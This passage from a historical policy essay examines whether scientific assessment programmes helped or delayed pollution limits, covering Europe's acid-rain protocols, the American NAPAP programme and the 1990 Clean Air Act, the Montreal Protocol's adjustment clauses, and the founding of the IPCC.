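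Sofia also required the parties to open negotiations on further cuts within six months of its entry into force, taking critical loads into account. A critical load is an estimate of how much pollution a sensitive part of the environment can receive without significant harm, according to present knowledge. The parties committed to working together to establish these loads, the reductions needed to meet agreed objectives, and a timetable starting no later than 1996.

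This was close to a trigger. The protocol set the date for talks and the evidence negotiators were to consider, but no finding automatically obliged any government to cut emissions. It still made delay harder than under the 1979 convention, because governments had agreed to a schedule for both research and negotiation, and could no longer put off further limits simply by asking for more research.

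### Using evidence to divide the cuts

To turn critical loads into national limits, negotiators also need to know where each country's pollution lands. A source-receptor matrix shows this. It has a row for each country that emits pollution and a column for each area that receives it, and each entry gives the amount or fraction that travels from that country to that area.

In an invented example, country A emits 100 kilotons (kt) of sulphur a year and country B emits 60 kt. According to the matrix, B's forest receives 0.3 of A's emissions and 0.4 of B's own, or 0.3 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 54 kt. That is 14 kt above the forest's critical load of 40 kt. A's forest is within its critical load. Cutting a kiloton costs 1 unit of money in A and 2 in B, perhaps because B has already made its cheapest cuts.

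| Plan | Cut in A (kt) | Cut in B (kt) | Cost to A | Cost to B | Total cost | B's forest receives (kt) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both cut 30 per cent | 30 | 18 | 30 | 36 | 66 | 37.8 |
| Cheapest way to protect B's forest | 46.7 | 0 | 46.7 | 0 | 46.7 | 40 |
| B acts alone | 0 | 35 | 0 | 70 | 70 | 40 |

The equal cut, which resembles the Helsinki Protocol's, protects the forest but costs about 40 per cent more than necessary. The cost of keeping one kiloton off B's forest is the cost of cutting one kiloton divided by the fraction that lands there. This comes to 1 ÷ 0.3 = 3.3 in A and 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 in B, so the cheapest plan makes every cut in A. But A would then pay for all the cuts and gain nothing, since its own forest is safe.

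Better evidence has therefore changed who should cut as well as how much, and has given A a reason to resist the plan. B could overcome that resistance by paying A. Even if B covered A's entire cost of 46.7, it would save money compared with the 70 it would spend protecting the forest alone. If B refused to pay, A might prefer the equal cut, which costs it only 30, or no treaty at all.

The result also depends on the accuracy of the matrix. If only 0.2 of A's emissions reached B's forest, the total would be 44 kt and the excess only 4 kt. Cutting 20 kt in A or 10 kt in B would remove the excess, at a cost of 20 either way. A modest change in one estimate would reduce the total bill by more than half and remove the case for having A make all the cuts. Any government that expects to pay therefore has good reason to want a say in how modellers estimate these numbers.

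Researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna, developed a computer model called RAINS for use in real negotiations. It combined pollution transport, each country's costs of cutting emissions, and maps of critical loads. *A Scheme for Sharing the Costs of Reducing Sulfur Emissions in Europe* (Bergman, Cesar and Klaassen, 1990) cites a calculation that the money needed for a uniform 50 per cent cut would lower sulphur deposition to 3 to 4 grams per square metre, instead of 5 to 8, if it were spent where it did most good. The paper also proposes a way to share the costs, which addresses the difficulty A and B face.

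The Oslo Protocol of 1994 was the first to use this approach for binding limits. It replaced the uniform percentage cut with different national ceilings on sulphur for 2000, 2005 and 2010. Britain, Greece, Ireland and Poland signed it, though none of them had signed the Helsinki Protocol. Byrne reports that comparing three models helped negotiators see the calculations as flexible and respect the process.

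Negotiators still changed what the science recommended. The critical-load maps left out the most sensitive 5 per cent of ecosystems in each grid square because protecting them would have cost too much. Negotiators then aimed to close only 60 per cent of the gap between sulphur deposition and critical loads. In the example, this would remove 8.4 kt of the 14 kt excess. A would need to cut 28 kt instead of 46.7 kt, at a cost of 28, and B's forest would still receive 45.6 kt, above its critical load of 40 kt. The evidence shaped how the parties divided the cuts, but they settled the total through political bargaining.

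### Did the protocols reduce emissions?

*A probe into the acid deposition mitigation path in China* reports that sulphur dioxide emissions in Europe and the United States have fallen by more than 90 per cent since 1980, and nitrogen oxides by more than 60 per cent. The fall in sulphur alone is weak evidence that the treaties worked, because it also happened in the United States, which joined neither the Helsinki nor the Oslo protocol. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate what the European parties would have emitted without the protocols.

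*The Oslo Protocol on sulfur reduction* (Finus and Tjøtta, 2003) compared the protocol's targets with two simulated outcomes. In the first, a Nash equilibrium, each country does what is best for itself given what the others do. It cuts emissions until the next ton would cost more than the damage it prevents at home, and ignores the benefit to its neighbours. Country A in the example would cut nothing. The second, the social optimum, counts the benefits to everyone.

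In Isaksen's summary of the result, the Oslo Protocol's targets were very close to the simulated equilibrium. The protocol therefore required little that governments would not have done out of self-interest, even though it used science more than any earlier protocol. Finus and Tjøtta add that stricter targets were not achievable, because countries would have had too strong an incentive to leave the cuts to others. On this account, the models made the limits cheaper to meet but did not make governments more willing to pay for cuts that would benefit their neighbours.

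The simulation takes the benefits of cleaner air as given, but joint research may have already changed what governments believed those benefits to be. A country that learns its own soils are acidifying has a self-interested reason to make deeper cuts. A protocol can therefore match the simulation's equilibrium even if the research programme helped make it possible. The simulation also relies on uncertain estimates of damage and control costs.

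Aakvik and Tjøtta used emissions data from 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002. They compared how emissions changed in countries that ratified a protocol and in countries that did not, a method known as difference-in-differences. If both groups would otherwise have followed similar paths, the difference between their changes is the protocol's effect. To see how often chance alone would produce such a difference, they also assigned 1,000 imaginary protocols to random countries and years.

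Aakvik and Tjøtta's 2007 working paper estimated the effect of the Helsinki Protocol at about 3 per cent a year and that of the Oslo Protocol at about 4. The published version, *Do collective actions clear common air?* (2011), found no significant effect of either. It allowed each country's emissions to follow their own curve over time, for example rising until the 1970s and then falling, and attributed to a protocol only departures from that curve. This is a sensible precaution if the trend would have changed anyway, but if the treaties changed it, the method counts their effect as part of the curve.

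Isaksen argues that this is what happened. She reran a version of their analysis and found that the country-specific trends were the main reason for the small and insignificant estimate. She instead built a "synthetic control" for each country that ratified, which is a weighted average of other countries, chosen so that its emissions before the treaty resemble those of the ratifying country. The estimated effect is the gap between the country's emissions and those of its synthetic control after the treaty. She used a global database covering 1970 to 2008 and left out Germany and many formerly communist countries, where political upheaval would have distorted the comparison.

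With 1980 as the starting year, sulphur emissions in the Helsinki countries were 23 per cent below the synthetic control after five years and 22 per cent below after ten. With 1987 as the starting year, when the protocol took effect, the estimate was small and insignificant. Nearly all the extra reduction had therefore occurred before or around the time the countries signed.

Isaksen considers 1980 the better choice because the convention had just been signed and governments could anticipate sulphur limits. She acknowledges another explanation, that countries whose emissions were already falling were more willing to ratify. These explanations are hard to separate. In France, for example, emissions fell much faster than in its synthetic control after 1980, but the country was also bringing many nuclear reactors into service. Matching on earlier emissions cannot account for an energy programme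 whose effects came later.

Isaksen's estimate of 23 per cent, even if correct, is the difference between countries that ratified the sulphur limit and countries that did not, some of which had access to the same EMEP findings. It therefore does not measure what EMEP contributed. Her control group for Helsinki drew heavily on Britain and the United States, which had both joined the 1979 convention, and EMEP's network covered Britain. If EMEP's findings also encouraged cuts in Britain, the comparison would leave out part of their effect.

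The results for nitrogen oxides are more consistent. Isaksen found emissions 11 per cent below the synthetic control five years after 1987 and 18 per cent below after ten. An earlier comparison of 23 European countries found that ratifying the Sofia Protocol was associated with an extra reduction of about 2.1 per cent a year, which over five years is close to Isaksen's estimate. The European Community also introduced rules for large power plants in 1988 and required catalytic converters in new cars from 1993. Isaksen thinks the protocol probably contributed to these laws but accepts that the Community might have adopted them anyway.

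Together, these studies suggest that joint monitoring moderately helped make nitrogen limits possible, but its effect on sulphur limits remains in dispute. They give little support to the idea that it delayed Europe's limits. The main polluters opposed limits before the programme had produced much, and West Germany changed its position while the research was still under way.

### The Gothenburg Protocol and its revision

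The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol set national ceilings for emissions of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and volatile organic compounds, which help form ozone near the ground. Treating the pollutants together made sense because several contribute to the same damage. A country might protect a forest more cheaply by reducing ammonia from farms than by removing the last sulphur from its power stations, and integrated models could compare the options.

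The European Commission thought the ceilings too weak to sign. The EU joined the protocol in 2003, after adopting stricter ceilings in its own law, and the protocol's ceilings took effect in 2005. EU law constrained member states more than the protocol did, but the protocol also covered countries outside the EU. Several states in eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia did not join.

The parties amended the protocol in 2012 to add national emission reductions for 2020, measured against 2005 levels. They also included fine particulate matter, tiny particles that people can inhale deep into their lungs. UNECE describes the amended protocol as the first binding agreement with commitments to reduce this pollutant. The amendments, which took effect in October 2019, also gave new parties more flexibility in the hope that more eastern states would join.

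A review completed in 2022 concluded that the amended protocol would not be enough to meet its long-term goals for health and ecosystems, and in December 2023 the parties decided to begin revising it again. As under the Sofia Protocol, the scientific findings led to new negotiations but did not automatically tighten any limit, so the limits set in 2012 were still in force in 2026. Any stricter limits will bind only the states that ratify them, and the 2012 amendments took more than seven years to enter into force.

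## The American acid-rain research programme, 1980 to 1991

The United States stayed out of Europe's sulphur protocols and dealt with acid rain through domestic politics and talks with Canada, where many lakes lay downwind of coal-fired power stations in the American Midwest. In the summer of 1980 the US government committed to ten years of research and, five weeks later, agreed to open negotiations with Canada within a year on cutting pollution. The research ran its full term, but the talks collapsed in 1982, and Congress did not pass a law against acid rain until November 1990. This history is some of the best evidence for the view that research delays regulation.

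The U.S. Congress set up what became the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) through the *Acid Precipitation Act of 1980*. Its task force included officials from twelve agencies, the heads of four national laboratories and four presidential appointees. The task force had to identify the causes of acid rain, assess its environmental and economic effects, and report to Congress every January with any recommendations. One of the Act's stated purposes was to limit harmful emissions based on the results. But the Act gave no agency new power to regulate, and it specified no finding that would trigger regulation.

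Congress allowed $5 million for planning and no more than $45 million for the following nine years, unless it later decided otherwise. Annual spending instead grew from about $17 million in 1982 to about $85 million in 1987, according to *Acid Rain* (1987), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) provided about 60 per cent of the money. The Bangor Daily News, in *10-year study says acid rain a problem, but not a disaster*, put the final cost at $537 million, more than ten times the original limit.

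NAPAP was a national programme, but the shared evaluation took place in joint work groups, which the United States and Canada created in their *Memorandum of Intent* of August 1980. The two governments noted scientific findings that continued pollution would cause extensive acidification in sensitive areas, and agreed to open formal negotiations by 1 June 1981. The work groups had until January 1982 to estimate how much pollution sensitive areas could tolerate, which regions it came from, and what cuts would cost. They had to use "available information", so the plan did not depend on ten years of new research.

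### Why the joint work groups failed

Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981, before the United States and Canada began negotiating over acid rain. In February 1982 Canada proposed that both countries halve their sulphur dioxide emissions by 1990. *Acid rain clouds US and Canadian relations* blames the lack of an agreement on the Reagan administration's objections to the cost. More sulphur blew north than south, so the United States would have paid the larger share.

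The work groups agreed on much, including the quantity of emissions, the cost of control technologies and the expected accuracy of the models that linked polluting regions to places where acid fell. Riordan, an EPA official who took part in the talks and managed much of the American research, explains in *Acid Deposition* that the groups broke down over damage to lakes.

Researchers had found fewer than 180 lakes in the north-eastern United States and fewer than 100 in Canada with an average pH below 5 (a lower pH means more acid). The Canadians wanted to use these lakes to estimate damage across the thousands not yet studied. The Americans objected that researchers had concentrated on known trouble spots, that nearby metal smelters had affected many of the lakes, and that soils vary in how well they neutralise acid.

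The groups also disagreed about a safe limit. The Canadian scientists had seen no acid lakes where rain and snow deposited less than 20 kilograms of sulphate per hectare a year, and proposed that figure as a target that would protect all but the most sensitive lakes. The Americans pointed to Scandinavian lakes that had turned acid at 10 kilograms. They preferred to estimate how many lakes would be acid at several deposition levels between 10 and 40 kilograms, and to leave the choice of target to politicians.

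The American approach described the science better, but it required an estimate for the whole population of lakes, which the American scientists said the data could not support, so it gave the negotiators nothing to use in 1982. Even on Riordan's account, both sides accepted that airborne sulphur had acidified a few hundred American lakes and about 100 Canadian ones. They disagreed about the extent of the harm, and they had no permanent joint centre, like those of Europe's EMEP, to produce a common calculation.

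Schindler, a Canadian lake scientist and one of NAPAP's sharpest critics, gives a less charitable account in *A View of NAPAP from North of the Border* (1992). He reports that the new administration replaced experienced American scientists in the talks with little-known juniors, almost all of them sceptical that acid rain was a problem. In 1983 the two sides published separate summaries with very different conclusions.

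### Research in place of controls

Congress was divided too. Members from New England, New York, Minnesota and Wisconsin wanted power stations to cut their emissions. Members from Midwestern states with high-sulphur coal opposed the cuts, as did Reagan. The opponents said controls could cost $4 billion a year for up to 20 years. They wanted more research, and time to see what earlier reductions in sulphur would achieve, before deciding.

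Riordan describes the administration's choice to pursue research as deliberate. The administration assumed that applied research could fill many of the important gaps in knowledge within the programme's ten years, and that widespread damage was unlikely in the next five to ten years. Supporters of controls set three conditions: their opponents had to show why each gap mattered to policy, the research had to offer a reasonable prospect of narrowing it within five to ten years, and the government had to fund the work. These conditions made it harder to keep inventing new questions, and they led to useful science. In 1984, for example, NAPAP began a statistical survey of lakes to settle the question that had divided the work groups.

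Canada kept asking the United States to cut emissions. In 1985 the two governments appointed special envoys. Reagan listed their tasks in the *Joint Canada-United States Statement on Acid Rain*, including consulting on existing laws, cooperating in research and exchanging scientific information. After the envoys reported in 1986, the White House announced more research and an $800 million programme with industry to develop cleaner ways of burning coal, but announced no emission limits.

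The clearest evidence of deferral is an April 1986 letter in which the head of the EPA, who also chaired NAPAP's governing council, explained why a Senate committee chairman had received no recommendations from the programme. The administration faced a specific demand for a rule, but the EPA head wrote that it did not believe it could reasonably decide on further controls "given the uncertainties in the science".

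NAPAP was also slow to report its findings. Its staff had drafted most of a first assessment by late 1985, after spending $6.7 million on assessment work. A new research director, J. Laurence Kulp, then decided to rework it, and the release slipped from 1985 to spring 1986, then October, then June 1987. Some officials told GAO that the draft was good enough to publish, while others thought it poor. GAO attributed the delays to staff shortages, disagreements among the agencies, long reviews and a bottleneck in Kulp's office. These are ordinary bureaucratic problems, but the delay suited opponents of controls, whether or not anyone intended it.

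### The disputed assessment of 1987

NAPAP finally released its interim assessment on 17 September 1987. In the summary, NAPAP concluded that acid rain had damaged only a small fraction of American lakes and streams. It expected no abrupt change in lakes, crops or forests at current pollution levels, and thought rapid further acidification in the north-east was unlikely. The Los Angeles Times noted in *Federal Report on Acid Rain Hotly Disputed* that these findings strongly supported the administration's case against expensive controls.

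Environmental groups attacked the summary but not the three volumes of research behind it. The Natural Resources Defense Council called the summary "political propaganda". Kulp replied that the programme was hiding nothing, and noted that it had acknowledged that some lakes appeared to have been acidified. The Canadian government published a rebuttal in *Canada critiques NAPAP interim assessment report*, and Schindler recalls that Canada's environment minister dismissed the work as "voodoo science".

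The most damaging objection was that NAPAP counted lakes as damaged only if their pH was below 5, although studies in Scandinavia, Canada and the United States had found biological harm beginning just below pH 6, at a tenth of that acidity. Schindler's team had deliberately acidified a Canadian lake from pH 6.5 to 5.05 and estimated that such a change would eliminate 30 to 35 per cent of its species, yet the lake was undamaged by NAPAP's measure. The summary also left out studies of fossil algae in lake mud, which showed that lakes in New York's Adirondack mountains had become more acidic during the twentieth century. The conclusion about crops had better support, since NAPAP had already cut back its crop research after finding no major effects.

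Kulp resigned, and according to Schindler a NAPAP representative later retracted the summary at a congressional hearing. Kulp's successor, James Mahoney, opened the findings to outside criticism, and the final reports were much closer to the critics' views. They accepted the threshold of pH 6 and concluded that lakes would recover fairly rapidly if sulphur emissions fell. They attributed the acidity of 47 per cent of acidic lakes and 75 per cent of acidic streams in the eastern United States to acid deposition. Schindler still found their short summary too reassuring.

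### The 1990 law

The final results of the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) came late for the legislation. President George H. W. Bush proposed acid-rain controls in June 1989, both houses of Congress had passed bills by the end of May 1990, and Bush signed the Clean Air Act Amendments on 15 November 1990. NAPAP circulated its findings in draft that year, but did not publish the final version of its integrated assessment, which brought together the costs and benefits of different controls, until 1991. *Benefit-cost implications of acid rain controls*, an evaluation of the assessment, found key gaps in the figures most relevant to policy.

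The law required annual sulphur dioxide emissions to fall by 10 million tons from their 1980 level, a cut of nearly 40 per cent. It also capped emissions from power stations at 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what they had emitted in 1980. The government would issue allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions, and a company that cut its emissions cheaply could sell its spare allowances to one that could not. The controls began with the largest polluters in 1995 and extended to most other power stations in 2000.

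The 10-million-ton cut was a round number, similar in size to cuts proposed in bills from the early 1980s. In the national allowance market, a ton emitted in Ohio counted the same as a ton emitted in Florida, although their effects on a lake in New York would differ. NAPAP had spent years and millions of dollars on a model of where pollution travels, but the model was of little use in a market that ignored location. Schindler adds that the model was not ready in time and would probably have made little difference if it had been.

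Two former insiders assess the programme's influence differently. In *NAPAP*, Milton Russell of the University of Tennessee and Oak Ridge National Laboratory judges that the programme had virtually no influence on the law. Janetos, who helped manage the EPA's research, agrees in *Lessons Learned From the Acid Deposition Research Experience* that most of the atmospheric research did not enter the debate significantly, but argues that a general understanding of the atmosphere made it possible to discuss targets, timetables and caps seriously. This is plausible, though much of that understanding predated the programme.

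Russell concludes that a programme of this kind should give assessment the same priority as research and treat communication as essential. He attributes NAPAP's weak influence to its failures in assessment and communication, and to politicians who wanted legislation more than a full account of the issues. Janetos criticises NAPAP for putting most of its early money into atmospheric science, although the public was worried about lakes and forests and ecological studies take longer. He thinks it should have done the atmospheric and ecological research in parallel.

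### Would Congress have acted sooner without NAPAP?

The main objection to the claim that NAPAP delayed regulation is that a bill lacked the votes anyway. Reagan opposed controls until he left office in January 1989. Robert Byrd, who led the Senate Democrats until that month, represented West Virginia, a coal state. His successor, George Mitchell of Maine, had long campaigned for acid-rain controls, and the new president wanted a law. Allowance trading also promised to reduce the cost of controls. Even without NAPAP, Reagan and the coal states would still have opposed a bill throughout the 1980s.

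Events after 1988 support this reply, because they moved quickly and Bush and Congress did not wait for the final assessment. But that speed also undermines the administration's earlier argument that a decision had to wait for better science. Riordan himself suggests that a decision requires less scientific certainty as public agreement on what to do grows. NAPAP probably did not create the opposition to controls, but it gave opponents a more respectable argument than cost alone. That argument may account for some of the eight years between Canada's proposal and the American law, but nobody can say how many.

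The programme was more useful once the law existed. Congress kept NAPAP going and asked it to report periodically on the results, and its *Biennial Report to Congress* contained the first evaluation of the law's costs and benefits. NAPAP (2011) later found that the emission cuts were not enough for sensitive regions to recover fully. The evidence could have been better. Janetos reports that agencies did not repeat the lake and stream surveys in a form designed to detect change, and that several forest research networks had lost their funding to newer interests by the early 1990s.

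### The 1991 agreement with Canada

The United States and Canada signed their Air Quality Agreement on 13 March 1991, four months after the American law. Its preamble, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Transboundary air*, cites the 1980 memorandum and the envoys' report, but the American commitments repeated the cut and cap that Congress had just adopted. Canada, which had already begun cutting emissions on its own, accepted a national cap of 3.2 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide by 2000. The agreement made these limits international obligations and required a joint review every five years, but it probably did little to make them stricter.

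The American law did demand more than power companies seemed likely to do on their own. Sulphur emissions had been falling before 1980 and might have fallen somewhat further anyway, but the cap was set at half the 1980 level and had to hold even as demand for electricity grew. The law's weakness was its timing, since Canada had asked for a 50 per cent cut by 1990 and the agreement gave American power stations until 2010 to meet their cap in full.

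## Ozone and climate assessments, 1977 to 2025

On 16 September 1987, the United States signed a treaty to halve its use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. NAPAP released its disputed summary on acid rain the next day. Earlier that year, when the head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) wanted a climate treaty, American officials had urged the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) to organise an intergovernmental assessment of climate change. The Reagan administration thus accepted limits on CFCs while asking for more study of acid rain and climate change.

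UNEP and the WMO sponsored the joint assessments of both ozone and climate, and many of the same governments took part in both, but the legal results were very different. By 1996, industrial countries had to stop using CFCs, apart from a few exempted uses. No treaty has done anything similar for greenhouse gases, and the IPCC found that average annual emissions in the 2010s were higher than in any earlier decade on record.

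### Ozone limits before proof

CFCs cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronic parts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules because the reactions keep releasing it. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

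UNEP convened governments and scientific bodies in Washington in March 1977. They agreed on a research plan and set up a Coordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer, which reviewed the evidence regularly but had no power over emissions. Some governments acted without waiting for the committee. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps.

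Talks on an ozone convention began in 1982, while the scientific case seemed to be weakening. In 1979 the US National Research Council had estimated that continued CFC emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 its estimate was 2 to 4 per cent. Governments also disagreed about what to limit, and each side proposed a rule it could already meet. Those that had banned aerosols wanted everyone else to do so, while the European Community, whose manufacturers had spare capacity, preferred a cap on production capacity.

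In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, a framework agreement that set no limits on CFCs, and agreed to keep negotiating towards a protocol. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their national research station in Antarctica had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model used in the assessments had predicted this loss.

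Early in 1986 the WMO, NASA and several other bodies published a joint assessment by about 150 scientists. It showed that atmospheric concentrations of the two main CFCs had nearly doubled in ten years. If emissions continued at the 1980 rate, the scientists expected a global ozone loss of about 9 per cent by the second half of the twenty-first century. Governments that had been relying on separate national reports now had a common set of figures. Negotiations on a protocol opened in December 1986 and took nine months.

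The Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it by 20 per cent from mid-1993 and by 50 per cent from mid-1998. The negotiators left the Antarctic ozone hole out of their deliberations. Nobody had yet established its cause, and research aircraft were still flying over Antarctica when the protocol was signed. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of more than 100 scientists, reported that CFCs were mainly responsible for the hole and that ozone had also declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced that it would stop making them.

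Governments had therefore agreed to halve CFC use before they had the strongest evidence of harm. The 50 per cent figure was a compromise between the United States, which had sought cuts of up to 95 per cent, and the European Community, which had wanted much less. Science more clearly influenced how the protocol measures compliance. Article 3 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987) multiplies the quantity of each chemical by its estimated power to destroy ozone, relative to CFC-11. A tonne of CFC-113, for example, counts as 0.8 tonnes. This lets a country choose which CFCs to cut first, as long as the weighted total stays within the limit.

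The protocol probably required larger cuts than its parties would otherwise have made. World CFC use had started growing again after the aerosol bans, so a 50 per cent cut from the 1986 level was an even larger cut from the expected trend. Some pressure to restrict CFCs predated the protocol, however. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* notes in its preamble that governments had already taken precautionary measures nationally and regionally. In the United States, a lawsuit had obliged the EPA to decide whether to restrict CFCs further, which gave American manufacturers a reason to prefer a treaty that would bind their foreign competitors too.

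### How the ozone treaty tightened its limits

Two clauses made the protocol easier to strengthen than Europe's acid-rain treaties. Under Article 6 of UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the parties must assess the control measures "beginning in 1990, and at least every four years thereafter". They convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment, and the panels cover technology and economics as well as atmospheric science. Negotiators therefore learn how much damage has occurred and whether substitutes exist at the same time.

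Article 2, paragraph 9 allows the parties to use these assessments to change the reduction schedule for any chemical already under control. They try to reach consensus, but the 1987 text also allowed a decision by a two-thirds majority that represented at least half of the parties' total consumption. The resulting "adjustment" binds every party, including any that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. According to the text quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, it normally takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary notifies the parties.

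The parties used this procedure in London in 1990 and in Copenhagen in 1992. The table shows how much an industrial country that consumed 100 units of CFCs in 1986 could consume under each version of the schedule, excluding exemptions.

| Schedule | Allowed in 1996 | Allowed in 1999 | Allowed in 2000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Montreal, 1987 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| London, 1990 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

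The London text, reproduced in a Marine Mammal Commission treaty compendium, also committed the parties to another review in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule", and they met that deadline. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that the Copenhagen adjustments became binding on all parties on 22 September 1993, ten months after the meeting. By comparison, the 2012 amendments to Europe's Gothenburg Protocol took more than seven years to enter into force.

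Adjustments cannot add a new chemical. That requires an amendment, which each state can decline to ratify. The London and Copenhagen meetings each produced adjustments that tightened existing limits and amendments that added substances. The London meeting also created a fund to cover developing countries' costs of switching to substitutes, and China and India joined the protocol soon afterwards. The parties have kept using adjustments for smaller changes, and a decision in *Adjustments to Annex A of The Montreal Protocol* (1997) cites both Article 2 and the assessments made under Article 6.

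The two clauses do not automatically oblige the parties to change a limit in response to a finding, but they make it harder for a reluctant government to avoid a stricter one. Under an ordinary protocol, the government can avoid the new limit by not ratifying it, whereas under Article 2 it has to block a consensus and then prevent a two-thirds majority, or leave the treaty.

### Why governments wanted a climate panel of their own

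UNEP, the WMO and an international council of scientific unions also organised workshops on climate change in Villach, Austria, in 1980, 1983 and 1985. At the 1985 workshop, scientists from 29 countries concluded that the first half of the twenty-first century could bring a greater rise in global temperature than any in human history. Most of the scientists came from developed countries, and all attended as individuals. The head of UNEP, Mostafa Tolba, had just helped bring about the Vienna Convention and wanted to repeat its success. He wrote to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, to urge action on climate.

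*Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) gives the fullest account of the American response. Agrawala interviewed several of the people involved and had worked for the IPCC. A board of US agencies discussed Tolba's letter in 1986 and could not agree. The Department of Energy objected to basing a treaty on the Villach report because government officials had not prepared it. The department also had a competing assessment, which it had promoted at Villach with little success. The White House considered the evidence inconclusive and expected action to be expensive. The EPA and the State Department were open to a convention but first wanted governments to help resolve the disputed science.

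The agencies compromised by proposing an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. This gave the Department of Energy its official experts, gave the White House time, and made an eventual convention more feasible by involving other governments. American officials also wanted to limit Tolba's influence, because they thought he had exercised too much control over the ozone talks and had alienated US allies in Latin America. A panel under both UNEP and the WMO would do this. The WMO's governing bodies took up the idea in May and June 1987, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change held its first session in November 1988.

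As Agrawala points out, the WMO passed its resolution on the panel a year before the two events of summer 1988 that are popularly thought to have prompted it. These were a severe heatwave in North America and a conference in Toronto whose participants called for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Both raised interest in the new panel.

Allan, in a bibliography of research on climate governance, reports the view that governments created the panel to "reassert governmental control" over the scientific process. Agrawala's evidence supports this view for the White House and the Department of Energy, but the EPA and State Department accepted the same proposal for nearly the opposite reason. Because their motives conflicted, US intentions are a poor guide to whether the panel delayed action.

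There was also a reasonable case for involving governments. In 1986 the three organisations behind the Villach workshops had set up a six-member Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, which did not have to report to any government. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist who belonged to it and later became the IPCC's first chairman, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle". Workshops held under its auspices in 1987 proposed limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala doubts that science could justify such a single global threshold, and argues that scientists have no special qualification to decide how much warming is tolerable, because that is a value judgement.

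The record gives some support to the claim that assessment delayed rule-making. Tolba had proposed a climate convention, and the most influential government responded with an assessment. Agrawala thinks the scientific case for a climate convention in 1985 was at least as strong as the case for the ozone convention signed that year, and probably much stronger than the case for the 1979 acid rain convention, so lack of evidence is a weak explanation for the wait. But he attributes the wait more to politics than to the panel. Influential governments had championed the ozone and acid rain conventions, but no such coalition existed for climate, and Tolba could not create a treaty without one. Even if the panel delayed a framework convention, the delay was shorter than the seven years between Villach and the convention's signature, because negotiations would have taken time anyway.

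Government involvement made the IPCC's conclusions less clear. The panel's experts write long reports, but government delegates approve the summaries line by line and by consensus. The chapter *Origin and Design* describes the panel's intergovernmental status as a direct channel for policymakers to influence its work. Oil exporters pressed for more emphasis on uncertainty, and small island states for more on urgency. The 1990 session in Sundsvall, Sweden, finished a day late at four in the morning, with delegates gathered on the podium shouting at one another. Agrawala found the resulting conclusions vaguer than those of earlier expert workshops, but easier to defend scientifically. He suggested letting a large majority approve summaries so that one or two governments could no longer hold them up.

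The same procedure drew in governments that had taken little interest. The number of non-OECD countries at the panel's plenary sessions rose from 14 in 1988 to 48 in 1990 and 98 in 1995. These governments would have given less weight to a scientific case made only by experts from rich countries, and any worldwide treaty would need their consent.

### What the climate reports led to

The panel published its first assessment report in 1990. Its scientists expected that, without controls, warming over the next century would be faster than any in the previous 10,000 years. By most accounts, this conclusion helped start treaty negotiations. One of the panel's working groups had also been discussing what a convention might contain. But Brazil and Mexico distrusted a process run by experts, and in December 1990 the UN General Assembly took charge of the talks with American support. A separate committee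 then negotiated the treaty while the panel assessed the science.

Negotiators completed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in time for the Rio Earth Summit in June 1992. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired most of the talks, told Agrawala that the convention would "definitely not" have been possible without the IPCC. Ripert knew the negotiations as well as anyone, but he had also chaired an IPCC committee, so he was not a neutral witness. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave his view some independent support in a 2025 advisory opinion, which found that the convention's preamble and provisions reflect the findings of the IPCC's first report "to a large extent". For example, the report noted that industrial countries produced most emissions and should take the lead, and the convention gives those countries additional duties.

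The convention set no binding emission target because the United States opposed one. Industrial countries accepted only the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels. More science was unlikely to change the United States' position in time, because it objected mainly to the cost.

In April 1995 the parties agreed in Berlin to negotiate targets for industrial countries. That December the panel approved its second report, which concluded that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence" on climate. Tim Wirth, the chief American negotiator, took this as a sign that it was time to commit to a legally binding treaty. The report therefore strengthened a negotiation already under way. The American Institute of Physics' *International Cooperation* calls the resulting Kyoto Protocol of 1997 a "modest first attempt" to limit emissions.

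As with ozone, science shaped Kyoto's accounting methods more directly than its targets, which came from bargaining. To add different gases together, the protocol weights each by how much it warms the planet compared with carbon dioxide, using values from the IPCC. Countries estimate their emissions with methods that the panel developed with the OECD. Agrawala considers these methods a rare case of an assessment directly informing decisions, since nobody could judge whether the parties were meeting their commitments without comparable inventories.

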